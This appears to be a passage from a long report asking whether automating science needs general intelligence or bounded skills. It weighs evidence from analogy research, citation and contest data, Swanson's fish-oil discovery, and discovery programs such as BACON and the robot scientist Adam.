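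Expertise seems to help people find analogies. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people had to say what a floating balloon is like. Novices usually chose something else in the air, such as a kite, while geoscientists usually chose something that rises for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea. If people learn to see past surface features one field at a time, this part of noticing analogies resembles taste in research problems and could be a bounded skill.

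*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) uses Gick and Holyoak's results to argue that people mostly solve new problems with knowledge of a particular domain, so it is unfair to require more of AGI. It also cites a study of mathematical analogies in which only 50–68% of people succeeded even after being told which numbers matched. This is a fair point about individuals, but a rare success can be enough for science, since one person who makes the connection can publish it for everyone else. A machine that never made such connections would eventually fall behind, even if most people hardly ever make them.

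### What biologists compare their work with

Studies of students solving puzzles may not show how scientists find analogies. *How scientists think*, from the 1990s, reports on a year the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He interviewed the scientists, read their drafts and grant proposals, and recorded their weekly meetings, where they presented new results and argued about them. He relied mainly on the meetings because people had to think aloud there.

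Dunbar found 99 analogies in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. He counted a comparison only if somebody used it to explain or change an idea, so merely saying that one virus resembled another was not enough.

| Purpose | Same organism | Another organism | Outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Designing an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Fixing an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 |
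| Explaining something | 23 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 |

Only two analogies came from outside biology, and both were explanations. In one, a scientist warned colleagues about a method that copies DNA a huge number of times. He said that just as a monkey will eventually type Shakespeare, the method will eventually produce something that looks right by chance. The analogy clearly expressed a point he already had in mind.

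Most of the analogies behind new hypotheses were to other organisms. For example, a scientist who wants to know what a gene does in malaria might look for a similar gene in clams. If biologists know what the clam gene does, the malaria gene may do the same. Scientists found 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms through similarities like this, usually by searching a database for sequences like the gene's. So more than half of these analogies depended on a search that a very narrow program can do, though a scientist still had to decide what the match meant.

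Dunbar and Blanchette also report, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, that scientists at meetings frequently used structural similarities and not just superficial ones, unlike the subjects in many experiments on what reminds people of what.

In one of the meetings, the group made a discovery. A researcher was studying two kinds of immune cell, one that causes disease in the heart and one in the joints. Everyone had assumed that each kind went only to its own organ, but he had found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the cells had in common, and the researcher compared them with cells from a colleague's experiments. The group then worked out that getting into an organ and starting the disease must be separate mechanisms. Dunbar had to disguise the details, but he says that every analogy in the discussion was to the same organism or another organism.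 He asked the researcher about the discovery four times over the next nine months. The researcher never recalled the analogies, or that the group had done the reasoning together.

These observations count against the popular picture of discovery, in which a scientist suddenly sees the answer in an unrelated subject. Dunbar suspects that scientists often use distant analogies to explain a discovery afterwards, and that other people then mistake the explanation for how the discovery was made. He mentions historians who doubt that the solar system helped Ernest Rutherford discover the structure of the atom, or that a vision of a snake helped August Kekulé find the ring structure of benzene. If they are right about Rutherford, Gentner's example shows how people understand an analogy but not how anyone made a discovery.

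However, sixteen meetings are too few to rule out that distant analogies occasionally help to form hypotheses. Only 23 of the analogies helped to form hypotheses. If one in twenty such analogies were distant, a sample of 23 would still contain none about 31% of the time, assuming they were independent. Scientists also think outside meetings, where nobody is recording them. And biology may have unusually many useful close analogies because living things are related, whereas a physicist trying to explain magnetism in 1860 had no database of similar forces to search.

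Dunbar considered whether distant analogies are used mainly in the early days of a field, and replied that the scientists he studied were developing completely new concepts. That reply is reasonable, but developing new concepts in an established field is different from starting a new field. Most published research probably relies on nearby analogies, though a few of the largest changes could still depend on distant ones. Citation studies are better suited to testing this because they cover far more papers.

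### Darwin's notebooks

Charles Darwin is a good test of the popular picture because he left both a memoir and the notebooks he kept at the time. In his autobiography he recalled reading Thomas Malthus's essay on human population "for amusement" in 1838 and at last having a theory to work with. Malthus had argued that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Darwin saw that the same must be true of animals and plants, so many would die young and those with useful differences would be more likely to survive.

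The notebooks confirm that Malthus mattered, but make the discovery look less sudden. Darwin had started his first notebook on how species change in July 1837, more than a year before he read Malthus's essay, and had filled it and later ones with facts, questions and abandoned ideas. The notebooks also give a different order of events. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he first understood how breeders select animals and then learned from Malthus how something similar could happen in nature, but his clearest comparison between breeders and nature in the notebooks comes after he read Malthus. Like Dunbar's researcher, he seems to have remembered the discovery better than the steps that led to it.

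This may be the best sort of case for the generality view, since an essay about poverty contributed to a theory of species. But the analogy was less distant than it looks, because Malthus began with plants and animals before turning to people, and hunger works in much the same way for both.

Notebooks also have gaps. Dunbar warns that scientists use many analogies as temporary scaffolding and never write them down, so an analogy's absence from a notebook is weak evidence that it played no part. This applies equally to nearby and distant analogies, and the nearby ones are probably easier to forget.

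### One mind or several

Darwin read Malthus himself, so one person knew both subjects. But he learned much of what he knew about breeding from breeders, through their pamphlets and later through years of letters. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, people shared knowledge faster. One researcher drew 11 conclusions from his data on HIV, and his colleagues limited, extended, replaced or discarded 7 of them. In that laboratory about 30% of the inferences combined premises from more than one person.

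A group can also supply the missing hint. Someone stuck on the tumour problem may never think of the fortress story, but a colleague who has just read it can suggest using it. On the bounded-skills view, specialised systems could help each other in the same way. They would need to describe their problems in terms the others could recognise, which the biologists could do because they were all biologists. Dunbar thought their overlapping backgrounds were one reason the groups did so well. His evidence therefore supports collaboration between specialists in neighbouring fields much more strongly than collaboration between, for example, a system for economics and a system for beetles.

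### Language models and distant analogies

Language models are trained on text about fortresses, tumours and plumbing, so missing information rarely stops them from finding a distant analogy. It is still unclear whether they detect such analogies and can tell good ones from bad ones.

Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, gave two stories and two business problems to 199 master's students and to GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Each story matched one of the problems. One story was the tumour problem with its solution, and it matched a problem about supply chains. The other was about survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. GPT-4 almost never missed a relevant analogy, but it often applied the wrong one because of a superficial resemblance. The students missed many analogies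 but rarely misapplied one.

GPT-4 noticed more than the students did, though it was far from being an AGI. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if noticing required a general mind. The result is limited because the tumour problem is famous and GPT-4 had almost certainly read about it, and because there were only two stories to choose from, while a scientist has to choose from everything she knows.

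More recent models seem better at using the structure of a source. Liu and colleagues had 140 people and seven models invent features for everyday products. Half of the people had to take inspiration from something chosen at random, and the other half started from a need of the product's users. The models did both. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested capsules of brine that seal scratches. Raters who didn't know where the ideas came from found the models' ideas more original on average, though less feasible. A random source made people's ideas more original at almost any distance from the product. It helped the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, only when the pairing was in the more distant half, perhaps because they could already make the nearer connections by themselves. The people were members of the public inventing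 features for products like sneakers and sofas, so the study doesn't compare models with scientists.

When models choose the source of an analogy themselves, they tend to pick one close to the problem's own field. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, asked three models for ways to solve research problems. Even when they told the models to borrow from other fields, 150 answers to a problem came from only seven or eight fields. They then told the models to list the objects in the problem and the relations between them, find another field with the same relations, and only then look for a solution there. These instructions, which roughly follow Gentner's theory, produced answers from about three and a half times as many fields.

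One model compared an implant that releases a cancer drug to a leaking underground fuel tank. The drug corresponds to the polluting chemical and the healthy tissue to the water supply. In both cases a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through uneven material, so software for tracking pollution might help predict where the drug will go. The recipe raised the share of solutions scored as novel from 22% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38% to 69% for Gemini 3 Flash. A language model did the scoring, but human judges also preferred the recipe's solutions for novelty 78% of the time. Shen, Druckmann and Zou tried some of the borrowed methods on four biomedical problems. On one of them, working out which cells communicate, the borrowed method beat every existing method they compared it with.

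The recipe worked like Gick and Holyoak's hint. The models had the knowledge and could do the mapping, but they didn't look far enough until someone told them how. But engineers can write this hint once and have a program add it to every problem, so no person has to supply it each time. That makes noticing analogies look much more like a bounded skill than it did in 1980.

There may be a limit to how much instructions can help. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for ten varied analogies to a story or metaphor. On average, each set of ten analogies fell into only about two groups of subjects. Methods that increased variety usually lowered quality. Some models from different companies also produced very similar analogies, so a research system that consulted several of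 them might gain less than its designers hoped. The two studies don't contradict each other, because this one used literary examples rather than research problems and its instructions didn't include a step for listing relations.

The argument from analogy is weaker than it first appears, because the experiments support only part of it. They support the claim that finding analogies takes broad knowledge. A system can't connect drug implants with leaking tanks unless it knows about both, and every model that made such connections had learned from text on almost every subject. Even if the bounded-skills view is right, then, automating science would need at least one component with very broad knowledge. But the experiments give no sign that finding an analogy also takes the practical abilities of the people who work in the other field.

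The need to choose between analogies is a stronger argument for the generality view. GPT-4 found too many analogies for a laboratory to spend a year on each. The geoscientists' success with the balloon suggests that expertise in the field does much of the filtering, though relying too heavily on the field's habits might have ruled out Maxwell's idle wheels. Maxwell's analogy also changed the problem he was trying to solve, whereas in the tests with research and business problems, people had defined the problem before the model began.

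## Publication and contest data on distant combinations

A paper that uses ideas from two distant fields will usually cite work in both, so researchers can use reference lists to look for distant combinations in far more research than Dunbar could observe. Several research groups have used these lists to test whether papers that combine distant knowledge do better than papers that don't.

### Usual and unusual pairs of journals

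Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers from every field of science. They noted which two journals were cited in every possible pair of references within each paper. They then compared how often papers that year cited the two journals together with how often this would happen by chance. They estimated the chance rate by shuffling the citations among all the papers, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received.

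The comparison gives each pair of journals a *z* score, which is the actual count minus the average count in the shuffled versions, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. Suppose papers cite two journals together 50 times in a year, and the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The score is (50 − 100)/10 = −5, so the pair is unusual. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a very common pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

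Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper with two numbers. The median score of its pairs shows how conventional most of its sources are. The 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of its pairs fall below, shows whether it also has some unusual pairs. The table gives the share of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, defined as the 5% most cited eight years after publication.

| | At least a tenth of pairs unusual | Fewer unusual pairs |
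|---|---|---|
| Median in the more conventional half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median in the less conventional half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional, with a few unusual pairs mixed in. The pattern held across decades and fields, and hit rates were highest for papers more conventional than about 90% of the rest. This looks like the work of people who know one field thoroughly and have borrowed something from another. The person who knew the field and the person who borrowed need not have been the same, since 49.7% of papers with three or more authors had the unusual pairs, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers.

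However, two journals that form an unusual pair in this sense can cover closely related subjects. A chemist who tests a new compound on rats might well cite both *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences*, and their subjects are much closer than a drug implant and a leaking fuel tank. Reference lists also show how scientists present an idea, which may differ from how they came up with it. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in working them out.

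The papers in the top right of the table had few or no unusual pairs, but their hit rate was still above the average of 5%. A machine that never combined distant sources could apparently write many influential papers. But it would miss whatever the other papers found, so it would fail to automate science if "fully" means reaching all the results that people could reach.

### Surprise, and specialists who travel

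In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) measured how unlikely a paper would have seemed to someone forecasting the next year's research. They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They scored each paper's combination of keywords, which show what it is about, separately from its combination of cited journals, which show which fields it draws on.

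Their model gives every keyword probabilities of belonging to various hidden groups, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. To score a combination, it calculates the probability that all the keywords belong to the same group and multiplies it by a measure of each keyword's popularity. Suppose there are two groups and two equally popular keywords, each with a 90% chance of belonging to the first group. The probability that they belong together is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second keyword had a 90% chance of belonging to the second group instead, the probability would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model therefore predicts that the first combination will appear more than four times as often, so a paper that contained the second would be more surprising.

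Most research was easy to predict. Given a real combination of keywords from the following year and a random one, the model picked the real one about 95% of the time or better. But biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Papers with the most surprising mix of journals were about four times as likely, and papers surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of those reached the top 10%.

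Part of the apparent benefit of distant combinations could come from peer review. Suppose that scientists write 1,000 ordinary papers and 1,000 surprising ones, and that 100 of each are good enough to become hits. Reviewers distrust the surprising ones, so journals publish 800 ordinary papers and only 200 surprising ones, including all the good papers of both kinds. The hit rates among published papers are then 12.5% and 50%, even though surprising papers were no more likely to be good. Shi and Evans don't claim that surprise causes success. They had no access to rejected papers, and they too suspect that the effect depends on the scepticism surprising work has to survive.

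Citations are also a poor measure of discovery. One of the most cited papers of all time describes a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA. Its mix of journals was more surprising than that of 97% of papers, but its keywords were more surprising than those of only 15%. Biologists cite the paper because they use the program, and it did not report a surprising fact about biology. Scientists also cite papers to disagree with them. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* points out that earlier studies of interdisciplinary work had conflicting results. In one, Dutch physics programmes that published more outside physics had less impact than those at the core of the subject.

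Papers that won Nobel Prizes in medicine only partly fit the pattern. Their keywords were surprising, but the journals they cited were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans think this is because prizes come from single disciplines, which undervalue work that crosses their borders. Alternatively, some of the greatest discoveries may need little from outside their field. If so, a machine could make them without reading broadly, though it would still have to find a new way to combine familiar ideas.

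Shi and Evans also compared three sources of surprising papers: single scientists with varied careers, teams of people from different fields, and scientists who leave their own field to publish for a distant audience. Shi and Evans call the third an expedition, and it was the best predictor of success. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to become hits. Expeditions did better even when the scientists had conventional careers and similar backgrounds.

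The result gives some support to the bounded-skills view, because it suggests that specialists can supply the missing idea by applying a method they already know to a problem in another field. But these specialists were people, who had to learn which problems in the new field were open and explain their solutions in terms its members would accept. That may have taken a good deal of general intelligence.

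### Problems posted to outsiders

Prize contests are a more direct test than citations, because somebody checks whether each solution meets a stated requirement. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems that 26 companies posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could compete to solve them. In most cases the companies' own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes for years. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems.

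One company and the specialists it consulted couldn't explain an odd effect in its toxicology research. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally have seen a toxicology problem, solved it with methods common in her field. Another company wanted a way to deliver a substance using a food-grade polymer. It accepted four different solutions, from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin.

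To find out whether such cases were typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). After allowing for differences such as hours spent, they found that each step outward raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The effect is small and statistically weak, and the sample had only 39 winners. The average answer was 2.9, so most entrants were not working very far from their expertise. People who thought a problem was completely beyond them presumably never entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect success to fall again at very great distances.

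The contests also select problems on which outsiders have an advantage. A chemistry company doesn't post problems that its own chemists can solve. The problems it posts are ones that the usual methods don't solve, so somebody with a different method has a better chance than usual. This would be true even if outsiders were useless for 99% of the company's research.

The winners don't seem to have known about more subjects than the losers. Both groups listed about ten scientific interests on average, and once Jeppesen and Lakhani allowed for other differences, people with fewer interests were slightly more likely to win. Nearly three quarters of the winners based their solution at least partly on one that they or someone else had already developed. So the breadth that mattered was probably that of the whole crowd. On average, about 240 people read the full statement of each problem, most decided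 they had nothing to offer, and 10 submitted a solution.

This suggests a way round Fodor's objection to routing, that a router would already have to know what each piece of information is relevant to. InnoCentive didn't need to know that crystallography was relevant to toxicology. It showed the problem to everyone, and a crystallographer recognised that her methods applied. Engineers could do the same with thousands of specialised systems, which would cost much less than asking thousands of people. Each system would need to understand the problem well enough to recognise a match, but it would only need to know its own field and, roughly, the one the problem came from.

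But more than two thirds of the broadcast problems stayed unsolved. Before each contest, company scientists and InnoCentive staff wrote a two- or three-page problem statement that outsiders could follow, with criteria for judging the answers. In doing so, they had already done much of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found a connection between two fields by reading what both had already published. People with Raynaud's disease have attacks in which blood stops flowing properly to their fingers, usually in the cold. *EpiphaNet* gives the steps of the search:

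1. Swanson searched for articles on Raynaud's disease. A few reported that patients' blood was more viscous than normal and that their red blood cells were less flexible.
2. He searched for articles on these properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's disease.
3. Some of them reported that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

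If A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. In this argument, the properties of blood are the middle terms, B. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson also used a third middle term, platelet clumping, which is high in Raynaud's patients and which fish oil reduces. Doctors in each field knew their half of the argument, but the two sets of articles didn't cite each other. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) admit in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that someone may have thought of the connection privately, and claim only that nobody had published it.

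*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) then reported a trial at Albany Medical College in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. Researchers timed how long cold took to bring on an attack. After six weeks, the typical time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

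Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his method. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and if fish oil made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as favourable as 5 to 1 about 12% of the time. His later prediction that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine had more support. By 1996, more than twelve research groups had found either low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took magnesium.

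Swanson did the first search by hand, but he and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote software for it, called ARROWSMITH. The user names two subjects, and the program collects the titles of articles on each, lists the words that occur in both sets and removes about 5,000 uninformative ones. It then shows the matching titles together, and none of these steps requires an understanding of the subjects.

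People did everything else. They chose the disease, decided which shared words to follow up, read the articles and judged whether the argument made medical sense. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that recognising a meaningful connection required deep knowledge of the subject. It is also unclear how much of the original search a machine could have done. *EpiphaNet* describes Swanson as starting from the disease and arriving at fish oil, but *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* says he did not search in this open-ended way. If he already suspected fish oil and was looking only for the middle terms, he had made the hardest choice before the search began.

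### Choosing from the candidates

Later programs that did start from Raynaud's disease alone show how hard the choice is. One ranked everything in the medical literature by how many connections it shared with the disease, and fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a more selective method, tested on articles from before Swanson's discovery. At most 8% of the 1,852 middle terms it began with were useful. The method learned to discard many of the useless ones and removed concepts of the wrong type, which raised fish oil from 128th place to 45th under one ranking method.

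A doctor who tested the candidates in order would still have run 44 other trials before testing fish oil. Some of those might also have succeeded, since nobody has tested the whole list. But we remember fish oil because it worked. Swanson and Smalheiser list seven connections they found in ten years and do not report how many searches failed. Judging a method by its successes makes it look much better than it would to someone deciding which candidate to test next.

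Language models have changed the method because they can connect two subjects whose articles share no words and write out the resulting idea as a project. Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, used GPT-4 and a map of 123,128 scientific concepts to propose projects that would combine the work of two researchers. The map links two concepts if they occur together in the title or abstract of any of 58 million papers. Research group leaders rated the system's ideas, and Krenn has used those ratings to study what makes an idea interesting.

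Using the map to choose which concepts the model should connect did not measurably improve its ideas, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what was on the map. Gu and Krenn generated some of the ideas by giving the model two concepts that nobody had linked yet and that another program predicted would lead to well-cited work. These ideas scored 2.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for ideas from random pairs of concepts and 2.41 for ideas that the model wrote from the titles of the researchers' papers alone.

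Ideas that involved a more distant colleague got lower ratings. This could mean that distant combinations are usually worse, or only that people are less interested in projects far from their own work, and the study can't separate the two. Heavily cited concepts raised citation forecasts but lowered interest ratings, which is another reason not to treat citations as a measure of a good idea.

About a quarter of all the ideas scored 4 or 5. In a smaller comparison, six physics group leaders rated ideas by doctoral students about the same as those by GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the students had only ten minutes per idea and could not look anything up.

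Gu and Krenn then trained a small neural network to predict the ratings from 25 measurements of where the concepts lay on the map, without using the text of the ideas. The group leaders had rated about half of the network's top-ranked ideas 4 or 5, roughly twice the share for ideas picked at random. The network is far from reliable, but this result shows that a very narrow program can do some of the choosing. Nobody has carried out the projects and compared the results with the rankings, so it is unknown whether the network can choose ideas that turn out to be true.

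### Who needs the broad knowledge

The publication and contest data give moderate support to the claim that science needs broad knowledge. Both citation studies found that papers drawing on unusual combinations had more influence, and the contests produced solutions that insiders had missed. But the knowledge was spread over a team, a crowd of competitors or a database of medical articles, depending on the case, so no one person needed to have all of it. A machine could presumably use any of these arrangements, or hold all the knowledge in one language model.

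The same data can't show whether science needs general intelligence, because every author and contestant had it. The specialists who succeeded outside their own fields may have relied on common sense and social skill at every stage, or may have needed little more than one good method and a clear description of the problem.

Swanson's case comes closest to separating the two. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that he was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. He had to understand what the articles reported about blood, but he did not need to be able to diagnose a patient or run a clinic. Doctors with those abilities tested his idea later, so a machine that did the whole project would also have to run the trial. The discovery itself required knowledge from two parts of medicine and good judgment about which clue to follow, and there is no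 sign that it required other human abilities.

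## Case reports of programs built for one kind of discovery

Swanson and Smalheiser's ARROWSMITH matched words in titles, and people did the rest. Other purpose-built systems, which engineers design or train for one kind of scientific task, have done a larger share of a discovery. They are the most direct evidence for the bounded-skills view, because none could do anything outside its task. The strength of this evidence depends on what people did before and after the program ran.

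DENDRAL, one of the earliest programs built for one kind of discovery, was developed at Stanford University in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. Molecules made of the same atoms can break up differently, as ethanol and dimethyl ether do. DENDRAL listed the structures that a given set of atoms could form, predicted how each would break, and kept those whose predicted fragments matched the measurements. Chemists supplied the rules about how molecules break. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, later learned such rules from examples.

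According to Ross King's Scientific American article *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, the researchers had hoped for automated instruments that could look for signs of life on Mars during NASA's Viking mission, but this was beyond the technology of the time. They could specify the task of interpreting a spectrum, but looking for life was much harder to specify.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, which Simon, Pat Langley and others developed from the late 1970s, looks for laws in tables of numbers. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three rules that it uses to find a law linking two quantities:

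- If one quantity increases as the other increases, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity increases as the other decreases, calculate their product.
- If a quantity is nearly the same in every case, propose that it always has that value.

BACON treats each new ratio or product as if it were another column of measurements, and applies the rules again.

Under Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. The table shows BACON's rules applied to real distances and periods from *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Distances (*D*) are in multiples of the Earth's distance, and periods (*P*) are in years.

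| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

1. *D* and *P* increase together, so BACON calculates the ratio *D*/*P*.
2. *D*/*P* decreases as *D* increases, so it multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*.
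3. *D*²/*P* increases as *D*/*P* decreases, so it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*².
4. *D*³/*P*² is the same for all four planets to within about one part in 10,000, so BACON proposes that it is constant. This is Kepler's law.

BACON's search is very short. Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt the program in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, and their version takes about 0.03 seconds on three data points. But someone has to set the tolerances, which determine how much values can vary and still count as "nearly the same". Miller and Banerjee follow Langley in counting BACON as successful if at least one setting leads to the right law. A scientist looking for an unknown law can't tell which setting worked, because that requires already knowing the law.

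The three rules don't mention planets or any other subject. With some additions, BACON also rediscovered laws about gases, electric circuits and the bending of light. Its method therefore works across quite a range of subjects, although the program has nothing like general intelligence.

Its most impressive result is probably Black's law, which the Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked out in about 1760. If you mix a kilogram of water at 20°C with a kilogram of mercury at 80°C, the mixture settles at about 22°C, not 50°C. Black explained this by giving each substance a specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, point out that the data Black used were at least 25 years old, and that the people who collected and published them had not found the law.

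BACON first found how the final temperature depended on the starting temperatures and the masses when both containers held water. When it changed the liquid in the second container, some of the numbers in its formula changed too. To account for this, it gave each liquid its own number, then confirmed that the same numbers worked when the first container held something other than water. If water's number is 1, mercury's is 0.0332 and alcohol's is 0.456, which are their specific heats. So BACON had introduced a new property of matter as well as a formula.

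However, the programmers had included the kind of liquid as a variable. According to Bradshaw and his colleagues, people before Black commonly thought that the final temperature depended on the amounts of the two substances and not on what the substances were. The programmers had therefore already given the program part of what Black got right.

BACON also can't determine where a law stops applying. Jan Zytkow addressed this in a successor, FAHRENHEIT, which takes larger and larger steps until the law fails and then narrows down the exact point. For 100 grams of water at 30°C mixed with 5 kilograms of mercury, it found that Black's law holds only if the mercury starts between −18°C and 142°C. Outside that range, the mixture would reach water's freezing or boiling point. If the bounded-skills view is right, automation will proceed by adding small programs like this one, each supplying a missing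 skill.

### Choosing the columns

People don't need Kepler's talent to do what BACON did. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 students the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented. Four of the students found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. They mostly searched through possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

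The experiment supports Simon's thesis that discovery is ordinary problem solving. But Kepler became famous for discovering a law that several of the 14 students also found, which suggests that the difficult part of the discovery was already done before the students started.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) called BACON flawed because it begins with representations that people have prepared for it. In a passage reproduced in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, they added that Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. They argued that BACON's programmers had unintentionally used hindsight by giving it only the relevant data in a neat form.

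Langley's original example used invented planets with tidy distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, but the rules work just as well on the real figures. The bigger problem is the column for distance from the Sun, which nobody in Kepler's time could measure directly. Astronomers calculated it from the planets' positions in the sky, assuming that the planets go round the Sun. An astronomer who believed that everything goes round the Earth would have had no reason to make such a column, so giving the program that column also gives it Copernicus's theory.

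After choosing the variables, Kepler still had to find the formula, which is the part of the discovery that BACON automates. He was already looking for a rule linking the planets' distances and periods in 1596 but didn't find the right one until 1618, though he also got better measurements in that time.

Bradshaw and colleagues, who created BACON, say that they are mainly concerned with getting from given data to laws, and that gathering data and inventing instruments are also important parts of discovery. The disagreement is about whether engineers could add the missing part as a separate program. Chalmers and colleagues argued that no separate module could supply ready-made representations, because perception, in the broad sense of making sense of complex data, can't be separated from the rest of thought even in principle.

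If they are right, it will be hard to divide research into loosely connected services, as Drexler proposed. But it doesn't follow that research needs general intelligence, because a program can combine representing a problem with solving it and still be extremely narrow. Their alternative was a program called Copycat, which builds its representation of a problem while it looks for an analogy, but works only on short strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, for example, it can suggest that *ijk* should change to *ijl*.

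Newer programs that search for laws still depend on people to choose the variables. AI Feynman, from 2020, can recover Newton's law of gravitation from a table of the force between two objects, their masses, their positions and the gravitational constant. As Battleday and Gershman point out, Newton had to come up with the idea of such a constant. He also had to decide that no other quantities mattered and that the force could act at a distance, without a medium to carry it.

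### Adam's experiments on yeast

Unlike BACON, which used data supplied by people, the robot scientist Adam collected its own. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland, Oliver and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam's work on an open question in yeast biology. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, and genes carry the instructions for making them. For some reactions, biologists believed that yeast had an enzyme but didn't know which gene was responsible.

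Adam started with a logical model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, and a database of genes and proteins. Its freezer held thousands of yeast strains, including strains that each lacked one particular gene. For an enzyme involved in making the amino acid lysine, the cycle went like this:

1. Adam checked whether the database listed a gene for the same enzyme in another organism, and found one in the brown rat.
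2. It searched for similar sequences in yeast, found three genes, and hypothesised that each of them carried the instructions for the enzyme.
3. It used its model to work out which chemicals should affect the growth of yeast that lacked one of these genes.
4. It grew the strains with and without those chemicals, and measured how much light passed through the cultures as they thickened.
5. It tested whether the differences in growth were larger than chance would produce, and used the answer to judge the hypothesis.

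King's group also designed Adam to save money. Adam gives each hypothesis a probability and chooses experiments that should eliminate all but one at the lowest expected cost, though it counts only the cost of the chemicals.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The experiments supported 12 that had no previous evidence, and for eight of those the probability of getting such a good result by chance was below one in a thousand. The researchers found strong evidence in the literature for six of the others, which Adam had treated as unsolved only because its database was incomplete. These six were a useful check on the method, but they also show that Adam couldn't find answers by reading papers, as a biologist could have. Of the remaining two hypotheses, one looked wrong and the evidence for the other was too weak.

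Growth is indirect evidence, so the researchers purified the proteins from the three genes in the lysine example and tested them by hand. All three worked as Adam had concluded, which may solve a 50-year-old puzzle. Two of the three were among the 12 new results, and the other ten rest only on Adam's own experiments.

King and colleagues write that once all the equipment and software were in place, the cycles needed no human thought. A technician still had to add supplies, remove waste, and stay nearby because the system often broke down. But people did much of the thinking beforehand. According to the University of Cambridge, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped to build the model of yeast and designed the basic format of the experiments, such as the growth conditions. They also worked out afterwards why biologists had failed to connect these genes with the enzymes. One likely reason is that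 yeast has several genes that do overlapping jobs, so removing one makes little difference.

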